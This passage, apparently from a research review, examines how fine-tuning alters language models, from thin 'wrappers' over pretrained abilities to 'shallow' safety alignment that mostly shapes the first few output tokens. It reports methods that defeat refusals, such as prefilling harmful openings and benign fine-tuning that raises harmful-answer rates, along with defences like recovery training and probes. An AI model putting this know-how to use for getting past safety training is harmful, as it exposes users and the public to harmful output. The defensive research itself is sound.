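Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, came closer to separating the influences by giving small Transformers controlled further training on tasks whose correct Bayesian answers they could compute. The models had to predict labels that followed either a simple rule or one from a richer family. Changing the training data shifted the models' implied prior on the richer family, while changing the training objective affected how sharp their predictions were, meaning how far the probabilities were from even odds. Sharpening predictions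 multiplies the prior and evidence terms of the log odds by the same factor. On a plot of log odds against shots, the tuned model's curve would therefore have a different starting point and a steeper slope, but would cross zero at the same number of shots.

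## Fine-tuning as a thin layer over pretrained abilities

A fitted learning curve describes behaviour, and very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. When a tuned model no longer does something its base model did, the ability may be gone, or it may still be in the network without reaching the output. Telling which requires examining the network's internals, which is hard if nobody knows how the base model did the task. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, avoided this problem by studying small networks whose abilities they had chosen. They found that fine-tuning rarely altered those abilities and usually added a small transformation on top of them, which they call a wrapper.

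### Networks with known abilities

Some of the networks came from Tracr, a tool that translates a short program directly into the weights of a Transformer. Because the weights come from a known program and not from training, researchers know exactly what the network computes. Jain and colleagues compiled a program that counts the letter a in a string, then fine-tuned the network to count the letter b instead. Transformers gather information from other tokens through attention, and the attention pattern in a compiled network is easy to read. Before fine-tuning, this network attends only to the a's.

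Other networks, with about 3 million parameters, learned their abilities from data. The training strings came from a formal grammar, which is a set of rules for building strings by repeatedly replacing symbols with others. Each string began with a token for the task (such as counting) and a token for the letter it applied to, and ended with the correct answer. The networks learned by predicting tokens, as a language model does, but the experimenters knew exactly which tasks the training data contained and how often each appeared. In one version of the data, 99.9% of the counting examples were about a's and 0.1% were about b's. In another, 30% were about b's.

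Fine-tuning then trained the networks to count only b's. In some of the tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a's, so a network that could already count a's could get the right answer without counting b's. It would only need to add one to its count of a's, and that extra step would be a wrapper.

### Looking for the old ability

After tuning, many of the networks failed when prompted to count a's. Jain and colleagues first tried pruning (deleting parts of the network). They used the gradient, the direction in which training would push each weight, to pick the neurons whose removal should most reduce the error on counting a's. In networks tuned with a small learning rate (small weight changes at each step), deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the counting of a's but made the counting of b's worse. Choosing the neurons required the correct counts of a's, so this was a kind of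 training too, but it is hard to see how deleting so few neurons could create an ability to count that wasn't already there.

They also used probes, which are single linear layers that predict the number of a's from the network's internal activity while the network itself stays fixed. Probes succeeded after most of the tuning runs, at about the same depth in the network as before tuning. They did clearly worse only when the learning rate was larger and b's had been rare in pretraining. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

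The remaining test was to train the tuned networks to count a's again. If tuning had erased the ability, relearning it should take about as long as learning it for the first time. The networks recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps where b's had been common in pretraining, but took about 3,000 where b's had been rare. A comparison network that had learned to count b's but not a's needed 4,500 steps, and succeeded only with the larger learning rate. The tuned networks' head start was therefore large where b's had been common and fairly modest where they had been rare. Deliberately training a network to give wrong answers about a's did not remove the ability any more thoroughly.

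Jain and colleagues repeated the retraining test on 91-million-parameter models that write children's stories from instructions. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists. In one version, they trained the model on stories that had no twist but were paired with an instruction to include one. That model then included a twist in 12% of its stories. The share rose to 56% after 30 steps of retraining on stories with twists, and to 69% after 300 steps. A control model that had never seen a twist in pretraining also started at 12%, but reached only 31% and 44%. The samples seem to be small, because nearly every percentage in the results is a multiple of one sixteenth. The loss on stories with twists is a more reliable measure and shows the same pattern, with the fine-tuned models reaching a lower loss than the control ever did.

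### When tuning did alter the ability

The effect of fine-tuning depended heavily on the learning rate. In the compiled network, tuning at a rate of 0.001 without the shortcut in the data barely worked, with only 27% accuracy on counting b's. At 0.01, the network learned to attend to the b's while still attending to the a's, and gentle retraining restored its old ability. At 0.1, it counted b's perfectly but could no longer count a's, and retraining at a small rate did not restore the original computation.

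The result also depended on the tuning data. When every tuning string contained the shortcut, the network kept attending to the a's even at the highest learning rate, and it scored 100% on strings with one extra b and under 1% on strings without one. In a different compiled task, the network finds the fifth-largest letter in a string by sorting the letters and then reading one off. Every learning rate except the lowest distorted the sorting step in that task.

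The thin-wrapper finding therefore applies to fine-tuning with a low learning rate, on a task for which the network already has a useful ability. Jain and colleagues similarly limit their claim to learning rates ten to a thousand times below the pretraining average. Much practical fine-tuning falls in that range, but nobody built a full-size model's abilities in by hand, so we usually don't know whether it has one that fine-tuning can reuse.

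### The same ability behind different prompts

The counting experiments don't show whether a wrapper is the same thing as a lower prior. Each prompt names the letter to count. Before tuning, that one token determined which letter the model counted, but afterwards it often didn't. Tuning may have raised the prior on counting b's so far that one token could not outweigh it. Or the network may have stopped using the token, since every tuning prompt named b and using the token could not improve performance. With only one such token in each prompt, there is no learning curve to distinguish a low prior from a low evidence rate.

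In an appendix experiment that comes closer to an answer, Jain and colleagues gave the network three tokens that all meant "count". In pretraining, one all-purpose token appeared with a's, b's and c's, while the other two appeared only with a's. Fine-tuning used only the all-purpose token, and only for counting b's. Afterward, the network could no longer count a's when the prompt began with that token. With either of the others it still counted them perfectly, provided that b's had been common enough in pretraining. In both cases, probes could recover the number of a's from the middle layers.

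So the ability survived, but fine-tuning changed which prompts triggered it. A lower prior on counting a's could produce this result if the tokens reserved for a's had been much stronger evidence from the start. That is possible, because the network had never seen them with any other letter, and it is hard to infer log odds from accuracies close to 0% and 100%. But it seems simpler that fine-tuning attached the new behaviour to the token in the training prompts. In that case, fine-tuning left every ability intact but changed what a piece of context is evidence for, which is not a change of prior.

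### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known version of the thin-layer idea for full-size models is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a few months before these experiments. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, while alignment (here, fine-tuning a model into an assistant) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". In terms of latent concepts, raising one concept's prior would pick out such a subdistribution.

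If fine-tuning adds only a thin layer over pretrained abilities, a few examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues built LIMA by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. Of these examples, 750 came from online forums and guides, and most of the rest were written by hand. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of leading assistants of the time. They judged LIMA's answer to be as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The training set included only 13 examples of declining a harmful request, yet LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts.

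Thirteen examples are unlikely to have taught the model what harm is. The small dataset is good evidence that the model already had most of what it needed. It is much weaker evidence about what the training changed, because a thousand examples are also enough to teach a new rule for reading prompts. For example, a base model may continue a question with more questions, but every LIMA example teaches it to answer a question that comes at the start.

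### How many tokens change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, directly measured how fine-tuning changes a model's choice of tokens. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 queries, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same query and the answer so far, and recorded where it ranked the chat model's token.

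| Type of position | Rank of the token in the base model | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 1st | 77.7% |
| Marginal | 2nd or 3rd | 14.5% |
| Shifted | 4th or lower | 7.8% |

Lin and colleagues found that 5% to 7% of tokens were shifted across three pairs of 7B models. In two of the pairs, the tuned model had been trained with SFT alone. The figure seems to vary a little with the sample, but it is small in every case. The shifted tokens mostly concern style and safety, such as "Thank" at the start of an answer, "However", "sorry", "cannot", or the "Remember" that introduces a closing reminder. In an answer about dog breeds, "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight were at unshifted positions. The shift also fades as the answer goes on, partly because the base model is by then continuing text that already sounds like an assistant.

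They then tried to make base models act as assistants using only a prompt. Their prompt, URIAL, uses about 1,000 tokens to describe the assistant and give three example answers in the desired style. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. With URIAL, the Mistral 7B base model averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its SFT version, and the Llama 2 70B base model averaged 4.74, compared with 4.67 for its RLHF version. The smaller Llama 2 7B base model scored slightly lower than its chat version, at 4.33 compared with 4.47. Lin and colleagues add that models may still need tuning for coding, mathematics and use as interactive agents.

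URIAL is the paper's best evidence that fine-tuning changes the prior. A prompt can only draw on abilities the base model has, so the base model must already be able to write like an assistant, and about 1,000 tokens of evidence are enough to make it do so. But the result concerns how the base model responds to context, and doesn't show that the tuned model would respond equally well to a prompt for a different character.

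The token counts are weak evidence about whether fine-tuning changed only the model's prior. Suppose a base model gives a 5% probability that a text's author is an assistant and 95% that it is a forum user. The assistant opens with "Thank" half the time and the forum user 1% of the time, while both write "Chihuahua" at the relevant point 90% of the time. Raising the assistant's prior to 99% raises the probability of "Thank" from about 3% to about 50% and doesn't change the probability of "Chihuahua". A large change in the prior can therefore shift very few tokens. So can a change in how the model uses the prompt, because much of an answer follows from the words just before it.

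Ranks can also hide large changes in probability. If tuning raises a token's probability from 51% to 99.9%, its log odds rise by almost 7, yet the position counts as unshifted because the token ranked first both times. And the queries were single instructions, with no examples or documents that conflicted with the tuned model's habits. A model that had stopped responding to such material could have produced the same table.

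### Few changed tokens can make a large difference

More recently, *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) studied what the changed tokens do in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained this way, measuring how far each version's full probability distribution was from the base model's at each token, which avoids the problem with ranks. The distributions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions under a training recipe called DAPO, and at more than 98% under SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe. SFT on the same base model changed many more positions.

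The team then let the base model write solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but replaced its token with the trained model's wherever the two disagreed strongly. They also did the reverse, inserting the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions.

| Recipe | Direction of the swap | Tokens swapped | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | trained model's tokens into base | 3.9% | 8% | over 25% |
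| SimpleRL | base model's tokens into trained | 5% | 26% | about 8% |
| DAPO | trained model's tokens into base | 7.8% | 8% | over 44% |
| DAPO | base model's tokens into trained | 10.1% | 45% | about 8% |

Under SimpleRL, fewer than 40 tokens per solution accounted for a threefold difference in accuracy, so a change that affects few tokens isn't necessarily superficial.

The team thinks that how much a token shifts depends on its role in the reasoning at that point, and the change doesn't look like a fixed preference for certain words. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at strongly shifted positions, but it hardly shifted at the great majority of its occurrences. The trained model's new first choice was usually among the base model's top three, so training mostly reordered tokens that the base model already ranked highly.

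Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, would count such reordering as elicitation. They define elicitation as changing the probabilities of behaviours the model can already produce with a limited budget for sampling and search, and creation as extending the range of those behaviours. The budget is needed because a language model gives almost every string some tiny probability, so without a limit every behaviour would count as one the model can already produce.

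Elicitation is not always a change of prior. A base model can already both refuse and help, so training it on a typical safety reward is elicitation. But that reward depends on the prompt, so the result is not a change of prior.

### What a new output layer can do

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial by restricting which part of the model could change. A Transformer's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, the final hidden state, and an output layer converts these numbers into a score for each possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze the whole base model and trained only an addition to its output layer, to match the chat version's predictions as closely as possible. This addition can change how the model words its answers, but not how its attention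 layers gather information from the prompt.

| Llama 2 7B | Base | Base with new output layer | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths, correct | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Harmful requests, harmful answers | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Truthfulness test, true and informative | 34% | 66% | 68% |

The new output layer recovered all of the improvement in safety. On average over the 7B and 13B models, it recovered 58% of the improvement in mathematics and 78% of the improvement in truthfulness. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to reasoning and the integration of context. In one example, the modified model sets out the cost of some pastries step by step, as the chat version does, but then adds 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The chat version correctly gets 694.

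The safety result is strong evidence that the base model's hidden state already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, so tuning could make the model refuse without changing how the network processes prompts. However, the new layer's contribution to each token's score depends on the hidden state, which depends on the whole prompt. The modified model refuses harmful requests but still solves maths problems, which shows that even an edit to the last layer can implement a rule about when to refuse, and that a shallow change in the weights is not necessarily a change of prior.

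The gap in mathematics is harder to interpret. Tuning may have improved how the network integrates context, as Chen and colleagues suggest, or the gap may only reflect the limited range of functions that one linear layer on top of a frozen network can express.

### Where more examples keep helping

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples and found that accuracy in mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take two steps to answer kept rising as a power law. In the Llama 3 models, formatting mistakes nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling.

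A comparison of two tuned versions of Llama 3 8B supports their case. One was trained on the 1,000 LIMA examples and scored 14.7% on grade-school maths, while the other was trained on 1,000 maths problems and scored 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the test problems, it preferred the LIMA version's answer 84.4% of the time and the maths version's 0.24% of the time. This also casts doubt on the original evidence for the hypothesis, since Zhou and colleagues relied on preferences of this kind.

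In their last experiment, which bears directly on the use of context, Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after the model's training data ended. Some questions asked for the fact itself, and others needed one further step, such as naming the father of the artist with the most-streamed song of the year. A tuned version of the model had trained on older two-step questions whose answers first recall the relevant fact. They tested the original model and the tuned version with and without the news item in the prompt, and concluded that tuning had made the model better at integrating new knowledge. The last column below converts their accuracies to log odds.

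| Questions | Model | Without the news item | With the news item | Gain in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Base | 8% | 49% | 2.4 |
| One step | Tuned | 32% | 86% | 2.6 |
| Two steps | Base | 12% | 34% | 1.3 |
| Two steps | Tuned | 27% | 71% | 1.9 |

In percentage points, the tuned model gained twice as much from the news item on two-step questions, 44 points against 22. In log odds, the difference nearly disappears on one-step questions and shrinks to about 0.6 on two-step ones, where sampling error is about 0.5 with 100 questions per cell. The conversion to log odds is rough, because accuracy over many questions is not the model's probability on any one of them, but the figures do not establish that tuning changed how much the prompt helps the model. They fit about equally well with tuning having made the model better at this kind of question with or without the news item.

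Getting better at two-step questions with more training is an improvement in the model's ability, which is closer to a change in the likelihoods than to a change in the prior, so this result doesn't support the prior-only account. One could reply that the base model already had a careful question-answerer among its characters and that tuning only made it more probable. But then it would be odd for thousands of examples to keep improving the reasoning when 100 were enough to establish the format.

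### Measuring superficiality by program length

Part of the dispute comes from vague terms, since "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" can all stretch to fit a result. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a single quantity. The complexity of a task at a given level of performance is the length of the shortest program that reaches that level:

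C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T

C(T, δ | θ) = the same length when the program can also use a model's weights θ

A program that solves maths problems from scratch would presumably be very long, but one that can call on a pretrained model might need only a good prompt. According to the hypothesis, many tasks of practical interest have high complexity on their own but low complexity given a pretrained model.

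Nobody can compute the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short ones that work, which gives an upper bound on its length. Their programs contained a compressed prompt, compressed training examples, or additional weights. With a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, the 32-billion-parameter base model Olmo3 reached 72.2% on grade-school maths. Without adaptation, none of the base models they tested scored above 30%.

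This answers some of the criticism. Raghavendra and colleagues showed that the last gains in performance take a lot of data, which the definition allows for because complexity can rise steeply with δ. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also object to equating what is superficial with what a new output layer can achieve. Retraining that layer gave programs that were neither short nor accurate, and they see no reason why easily accessible knowledge must be linear.

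They then compared models at different stages of training. Programs that used a randomly initialised Olmo3 7B never got above 1.1% on the maths problems, whereas those that used the pretrained model reached 67.6%. A pretrained model could need a very long program to perform at its best. With SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, performance on the maths problems kept improving until programs reached about 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, much shorter programs were enough. Lengthening them beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made little difference for either model, and the paper's conclusion gives the length needed for high performance as less than a kilobyte.

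The size of the drop may be overstated. The longest program is probably a complete retrained copy of the model, since six gigabytes is roughly what it takes to store all of SmolLM3's weights at 16 bits each. A much shorter program that nobody has found might do as well. The post-training data also included the training sets for the maths and instruction-following tests, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the effect. They ran two further tasks to check for this.

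A concept with a lower prior tends to need a longer program, because the prompt has to supply more evidence to call it up. Raising the prior on a competent problem-solver would therefore shorten the program, as observed. But a higher evidence rate would also shorten it, because each prompt token would supply more evidence. The measured complexity would also fall if post-training taught the model to solve the problems better, because the program would no longer have to supply that skill.

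## Safety training and the first few output tokens

When a chat model declines a harmful request, it usually does so in its first few words. Safety training could therefore look successful even if it changed only those words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this is largely what happens. They use the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that moves the probabilities of the first few output tokens far from the base model's but leaves the later ones nearly unchanged. Lin and colleagues had found that the effect of ordinary instruction tuning also shrinks at later tokens.

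Qi and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The chat version of Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma's opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. They then made the base models begin their answers with similar phrases.

| Start of the answer | Harmful answers, Llama 2 7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma 7B base |
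|---|---|---|
| Model's own choice | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The chat versions, with no opening supplied, gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the requests. Starting the base models' answers with five words of refusal therefore made them about as safe as the chat versions.

To see where tuning had acted, Qi and colleagues gave each model the same harmful answers before and after tuning and measured the KL divergence between the two versions' predictions at every position. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. This is a weakness in practice, because a tuned model that has started a harmful answer tends to continue it.

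A further experiment suggests that safety depends heavily on the first few output tokens. Fine-tuning the Llama chat model on harmless dialogue summaries raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. When the training loss strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries scored almost as well (50.1, compared with 51.7 without this constraint).

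### Output tokens as evidence

A model's output becomes part of its context, so each token it generates is evidence about what kind of answer it is generating. Suppose "refuse" and "comply" are two latent concepts, and the tuned and base models differ only in their odds of refusing a harmful request, which are 99 to 1 in the tuned model and 1 to 9 in the base model. Now suppose the answer contains a token that is 1,000 times as probable under "comply" as under "refuse", followed by another such token.

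| Compliant tokens so far | Refusal, tuned | Refusal, base | Gap in log odds | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 10% | 6.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 9% | 0.01% | 6.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.00001% | 6.8 | 0.0006 |

Only the models' priors differ, so their beliefs are far apart at the start, but they agree two tokens later. The gap in log odds remains, but it has little effect by then because both models assign almost all their probability to a compliant answer. The last column gives the divergence between the two models' beliefs about the concept. If the models share the same likelihoods, their next-token predictions can't diverge by more than this, because each prediction is an average over the two concepts, weighted by these beliefs.

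So the prior-only account predicts shallow alignment. It also explains the refusal phrases, which are evidence in the other direction. Going by the rates above, "I apologize" multiplied the odds of a harmless answer by about 13 in the Llama base model, and "I apologize, but I cannot" multiplied them by about 100. (As before, converting rates to odds is only approximate.)

The fit is weaker evidence than it appears, because many other mechanisms would produce it. For example, a network that learned to check for harm only at the start of its answer would show the same fading divergence. The 99-to-1 odds also apply only to harmful requests, so the shift depends on the prompt, as it does with typical safety rewards.

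A stricter test adds up how much tuning suppresses a harmful answer over its whole length. If the tuned model still assigns "comply" a prior of 1%, it must assign any compliant answer at least 1% of the probability a pure complier would. The total suppression, measured in natural logs, therefore cannot exceed ln 100, or about 4.6, however long the answer is.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, measured this suppression token by token. They took three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters whose safety training had been removed and retrained them with DPO. At positions 20 to 100 of harmful answers, standard DPO lowered the log probability of each token by 3.3 on average, or about 267 in total. A change of prior alone could explain this only if the prior on compliance were around e⁻²⁶⁷, yet the same models still gave harmful answers to 23.5% of the requests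 in three safety benchmarks. DPO must therefore have made the harmful text itself less probable, which is a change in the likelihoods. Arora and colleagues found the same side effect of DPO in their small synthetic models.

### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues proposed a remedy called safety recovery examples. They took 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal, and fine-tuned the Llama chat model further. They trained it to refuse immediately half the time and, the other half, to refuse after the first k tokens of the harmful answer, with k between 1 and 100. They also mixed in ordinary instructions, paired with the model's own earlier answers, to preserve the rest of its behaviour. The recovery examples break off mid-sentence and read strangely, and Qi and colleagues note that human annotators would be unlikely to write them.

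The table shows how often the model went on to give a harmful answer. The last row converts the improvement to log odds.

| Harmful tokens already in the answer | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% |
| After recovery training | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Fall in log odds | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.3 |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on general instructions fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

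This suggests that the model no longer treats its own earlier words as decisive, which is a change in how it uses context. The training objective favors this change. The target is a refusal for every value of k, so the loss is lowest when the harmful tokens have no influence on whether the model refuses.

The last row of the table complicates this because it shows a fall of roughly the same size at every depth, as a change of prior would produce. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) gives a similar theoretical result for an objective that penalises the model for failing to turn back from a harmful answer. Once the text so far has settled whether the answer is harmful, the best solution adds a fixed amount to the base model's log odds of a refusal token. This amount is the same at every position if the penalty weights all positions equally.

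The retrained model's rate of harmful answers with no harmful tokens at the start would show whether recovery training changed only the prior. The chat model's rate was at most 1.5% with no harmful tokens and 42.1% after five, so its log odds rose by at least 3.9. If only the prior had changed, the retrained model's log odds would rise by the same amount to reach its rate of 2.8% after five tokens, so its rate with none would have to be 0.06% or less. A test with 330 requests can't distinguish that from, say, 0.5%.

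Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* by varying where in the answer the lapse into harmful text occurs. They fine-tuned the same Llama chat model on plain refusals, on recoveries from a lapse at the start, or on recoveries from a lapse partway through a refusal. The table gives the share of harmful answers after a 25-token lapse.

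| Training | Lapse at the start | Lapse partway through |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% | 76.6% |
| Recoveries from the start | 3.8% | 18.4% |
| Recoveries from partway through | 6.5% | 2.7% |

Compared with plain refusals, recovery training at the start lowered the log odds of a harmful answer by 4.3 for lapses at the start, but by only 2.7 for later lapses. The other recovery training lowered them by 3.8 for lapses at the start and 4.8 for later ones. If training had changed only the prior on refusing, the reduction would be the same for both positions. Instead, it was larger where the training examples had placed the lapse. So recovery training does change how the model uses its own earlier output, though the change seems fairly closely tied to the situations it was trained on.

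Adding a third latent concept, an author who starts to comply and then refuses, could rescue the prior-only account only if the model had already learned that concept in pretraining. Such an author predicts the same harmful tokens as a complier until the refusal begins, so those tokens are weak evidence about which of the two is writing, and recovery would barely depend on depth. But text that breaks off in the middle of an instruction and turns into a stock refusal must be very rare in pretraining data. Safety training would therefore have to create most of the concept, which again means changing the likelihoods.

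### Why ordinary safety training stays near the start

Qi and colleagues attribute safety training's concentration on the first few output tokens to the training data. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful advice and then refuse. In RLHF, the model is scored on its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening that could be penalised.

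Young argues that a shallow solution is optimal when training minimises expected harm with a KL penalty for leaving the base model, so more training wouldn't help. The training signal at position t depends on how much the choice of the next token changes the answer's expected harm, given its first t tokens. Past a point that Young calls the harm horizon, the tokens so far have already determined how harmful the answer is, so the gradient is exactly zero. The formula for the KL-regularised optimum gives the same result. Once the reward is fixed, the formula multiplies the probability of every possible continuation by the same factor, which cancels, so the tuned model continues exactly as the base model would.

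The argument assumes that the first few tokens determine whether an answer is harmful. This isn't strictly true if a grader would accept an answer that began harmfully and then broke off. But when a model almost never breaks off, the expected harm is nearly the same whichever likely token comes next, so the training signal on later tokens is still weak.

Lyu and colleagues attribute the effect to autoregressive consistency, their term for a model's tendency to continue whatever it has started. Once a refusal is a few words old, the base model already predicts the rest with confidence, and a token that is already likely contributes little gradient. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the base model gives each later token a probability near 1, SFT and DPO change the later predictions little. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply over the first few positions,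 for both refusals and harmful answers, but levelled off at around 0.5. Later gradients should therefore be weaker without vanishing. This explanation is close to a restatement of the prior-only account in terms of gradients, since in both the base model can already continue a refusal and mainly has to learn when to start one.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the same pattern to incomplete training. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so they receive gradient from more terms of the loss than late tokens do. In Llama 3.1 8B, the divergence between the aligned and base models fell from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at later ones. The paper treats tokens to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the tuned model does as a sign of incomplete training. Most of these tokens are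 punctuation, formatting and common words.

The existence of such tokens proves little, because probabilities add up to one and any two models that differ will each favour some tokens more than the other does. Bach and colleagues' intervention is more informative. They penalised these tokens during generation, in proportion to the difference between the two models. This cut harmful continuations from 47.5% to 0.2%, while the score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 68.0 to 66.8. Ordinary tuning had evidently left some trace at later positions, and amplifying it was enough to bring refusals back. Under the prior-only account, tuning would also leave a trace, since the gap of 6.8 in the illustration persists after the divergence has gone, but the later divergence would not be as large as 0.5. Something other than the prior on refusing must differ there, and formatting habits are an obvious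 candidate.

These explanations give the same account of where the training signal goes but differ on whether ordinary methods could send it elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues provide a useful test because they deepened the effect without any recovery examples. They sorted the usual preference pairs from easy to hard, trained in three stages, and after each stage made the current model the new reference from which DPO measures drift. Mean suppression at positions 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0 per token. This is evidence against the strongest form of Young's conclusion, that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment however well they are optimised. It doesn't fully refute that conclusion, because DPO learns from pre-written harmful answers, which provide a signal at positions the model would seldom reach by itself, and moving the reference allows more total drift than a fixed penalty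 would. The depth of safety training seems to depend on the data and the procedure, both of which developers can change.

### What the model still registers later on

A model that continues a harmful answer may still represent the answer as harmful. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested this in chat models from several families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. They took the assistant header, a short sequence of special tokens that marks the start of the model's turn, and inserted it again in the middle of an answer. They then trained a linear probe on the model's internal activity at that point. The probes distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy. Probes on the last ordinary token of the answer did consistently worse.

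The header can also make a model start refusing again. Claude Sonnet 4, which resists harmful openings better than most of the models tested, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of harmful text. When the header reappeared, it refused over 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens.

This result is hard to explain if tokens act simply as evidence. The same harmful text makes the model more likely to comply in the middle of a turn but more likely to refuse when a new turn has just begun. The header may introduce a new answer, for which the prior counts afresh, but then the model must have learned to apply that prior at a particular marker, much as the counting networks of Jain and colleagues tied their new behaviour to the token that had appeared in tuning. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) makes the related argument that when the safety targets for reasoning models are as uniform as stock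 refusals, training favours simple cues such as chat formatting and alarming keywords over the meaning of the request. Zhang and colleagues ran their probes only on tuned models, so the results can't show whether tuning created the information about harm. Base models may well have it too.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well recovery training works after long stretches of harmful text. After 500 tokens, an ordinary Gemma 2 9B model refused between 0% and 1.3% of the time across four sets of requests, while a version with recovery training refused 47% to 61% of the time. The improvement was large but well short of the near-complete recovery that Qi and colleagues found in Llama 2 after 40 tokens.

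### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, which puts far more of their own text between the request and the reply. That text strongly influences them. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four models continue from the opening reasoning of a less safe model, and the average share of safe answers fell from 58% to 37%. When the least safe model continued from the safest model's reasoning, its share of safe answers rose from 14% to 51%.

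They then used reinforcement learning to teach models to overrule bad reasoning. Some harmful requests came with reasoning that favoured helping, and some harmless requests came with reasoning that favoured refusing. The reward depended only on the final answer, so a model that followed the reasoning would score badly on both. Safety scores on plainly harmful requests were 12.3% higher than with the same reinforcement learning without the flawed reasoning, and helpfulness on harmless requests that models tend to refuse was 7.8% higher.

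This is the clearest case in safety training of a change that no single shift in the prior could produce. The models became both safer and more helpful, whereas shifting only their prior on refusing would have improved one and worsened the other. To improve on both, a model must give more weight to the request or less to its own earlier reasoning, and either would change how it uses context. *Self-ReSET* (2026) takes a similar approach, but the flawed reasoning comes from the model's own earlier mistakes, which the training system stores and replays.

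Some recent safety training doesn't produce the shallow pattern. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models of 1.5 to 671 billion parameters with separate rewards for recognising the risk in a request, staying harmless, reaching an answer consistent with the reasoning, and offering something useful. Divergence from the starting model was high throughout the output on safety data and low on general data. The comparison with Qi and colleagues is loose, since they measured divergence on a fixed set of harmful answers, while Sun and colleagues report an average over a safety dataset. Still, if only the prior had changed, divergence should fade once an answer has made clear whether it is a refusal. Sustained divergence suggests that the text itself is new. That fits the training, which began by teaching the models a set pattern of assessing the request, naming the risk,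 explaining it, refusing and suggesting an alternative.

Writing an assessment first does not always have this effect. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment of the request, then a token that records its decision. The divergence between the tuned and untuned models spreads across the assessment, peaks around the decision and then fades, so the later text is again much like the untuned model's. The decision token plays the same role as "I cannot" in an older chat model.

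The finding that safety training mainly affects the first few output tokens therefore still describes chat models whose safety training was mainly direct refusals, such as Llama 2, Gemma and Llama 3. The behaviour that goes with it also appears in the 2025 model gpt-oss, and in Claude Sonnet 4 at greater depth. The finding poorly describes models trained on examples of recovery, the curriculum-trained models of Kumar and colleagues, and reasoning models whose rewards cover the reasoning as well as the answer.

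## When the prompt contradicts what the model remembers

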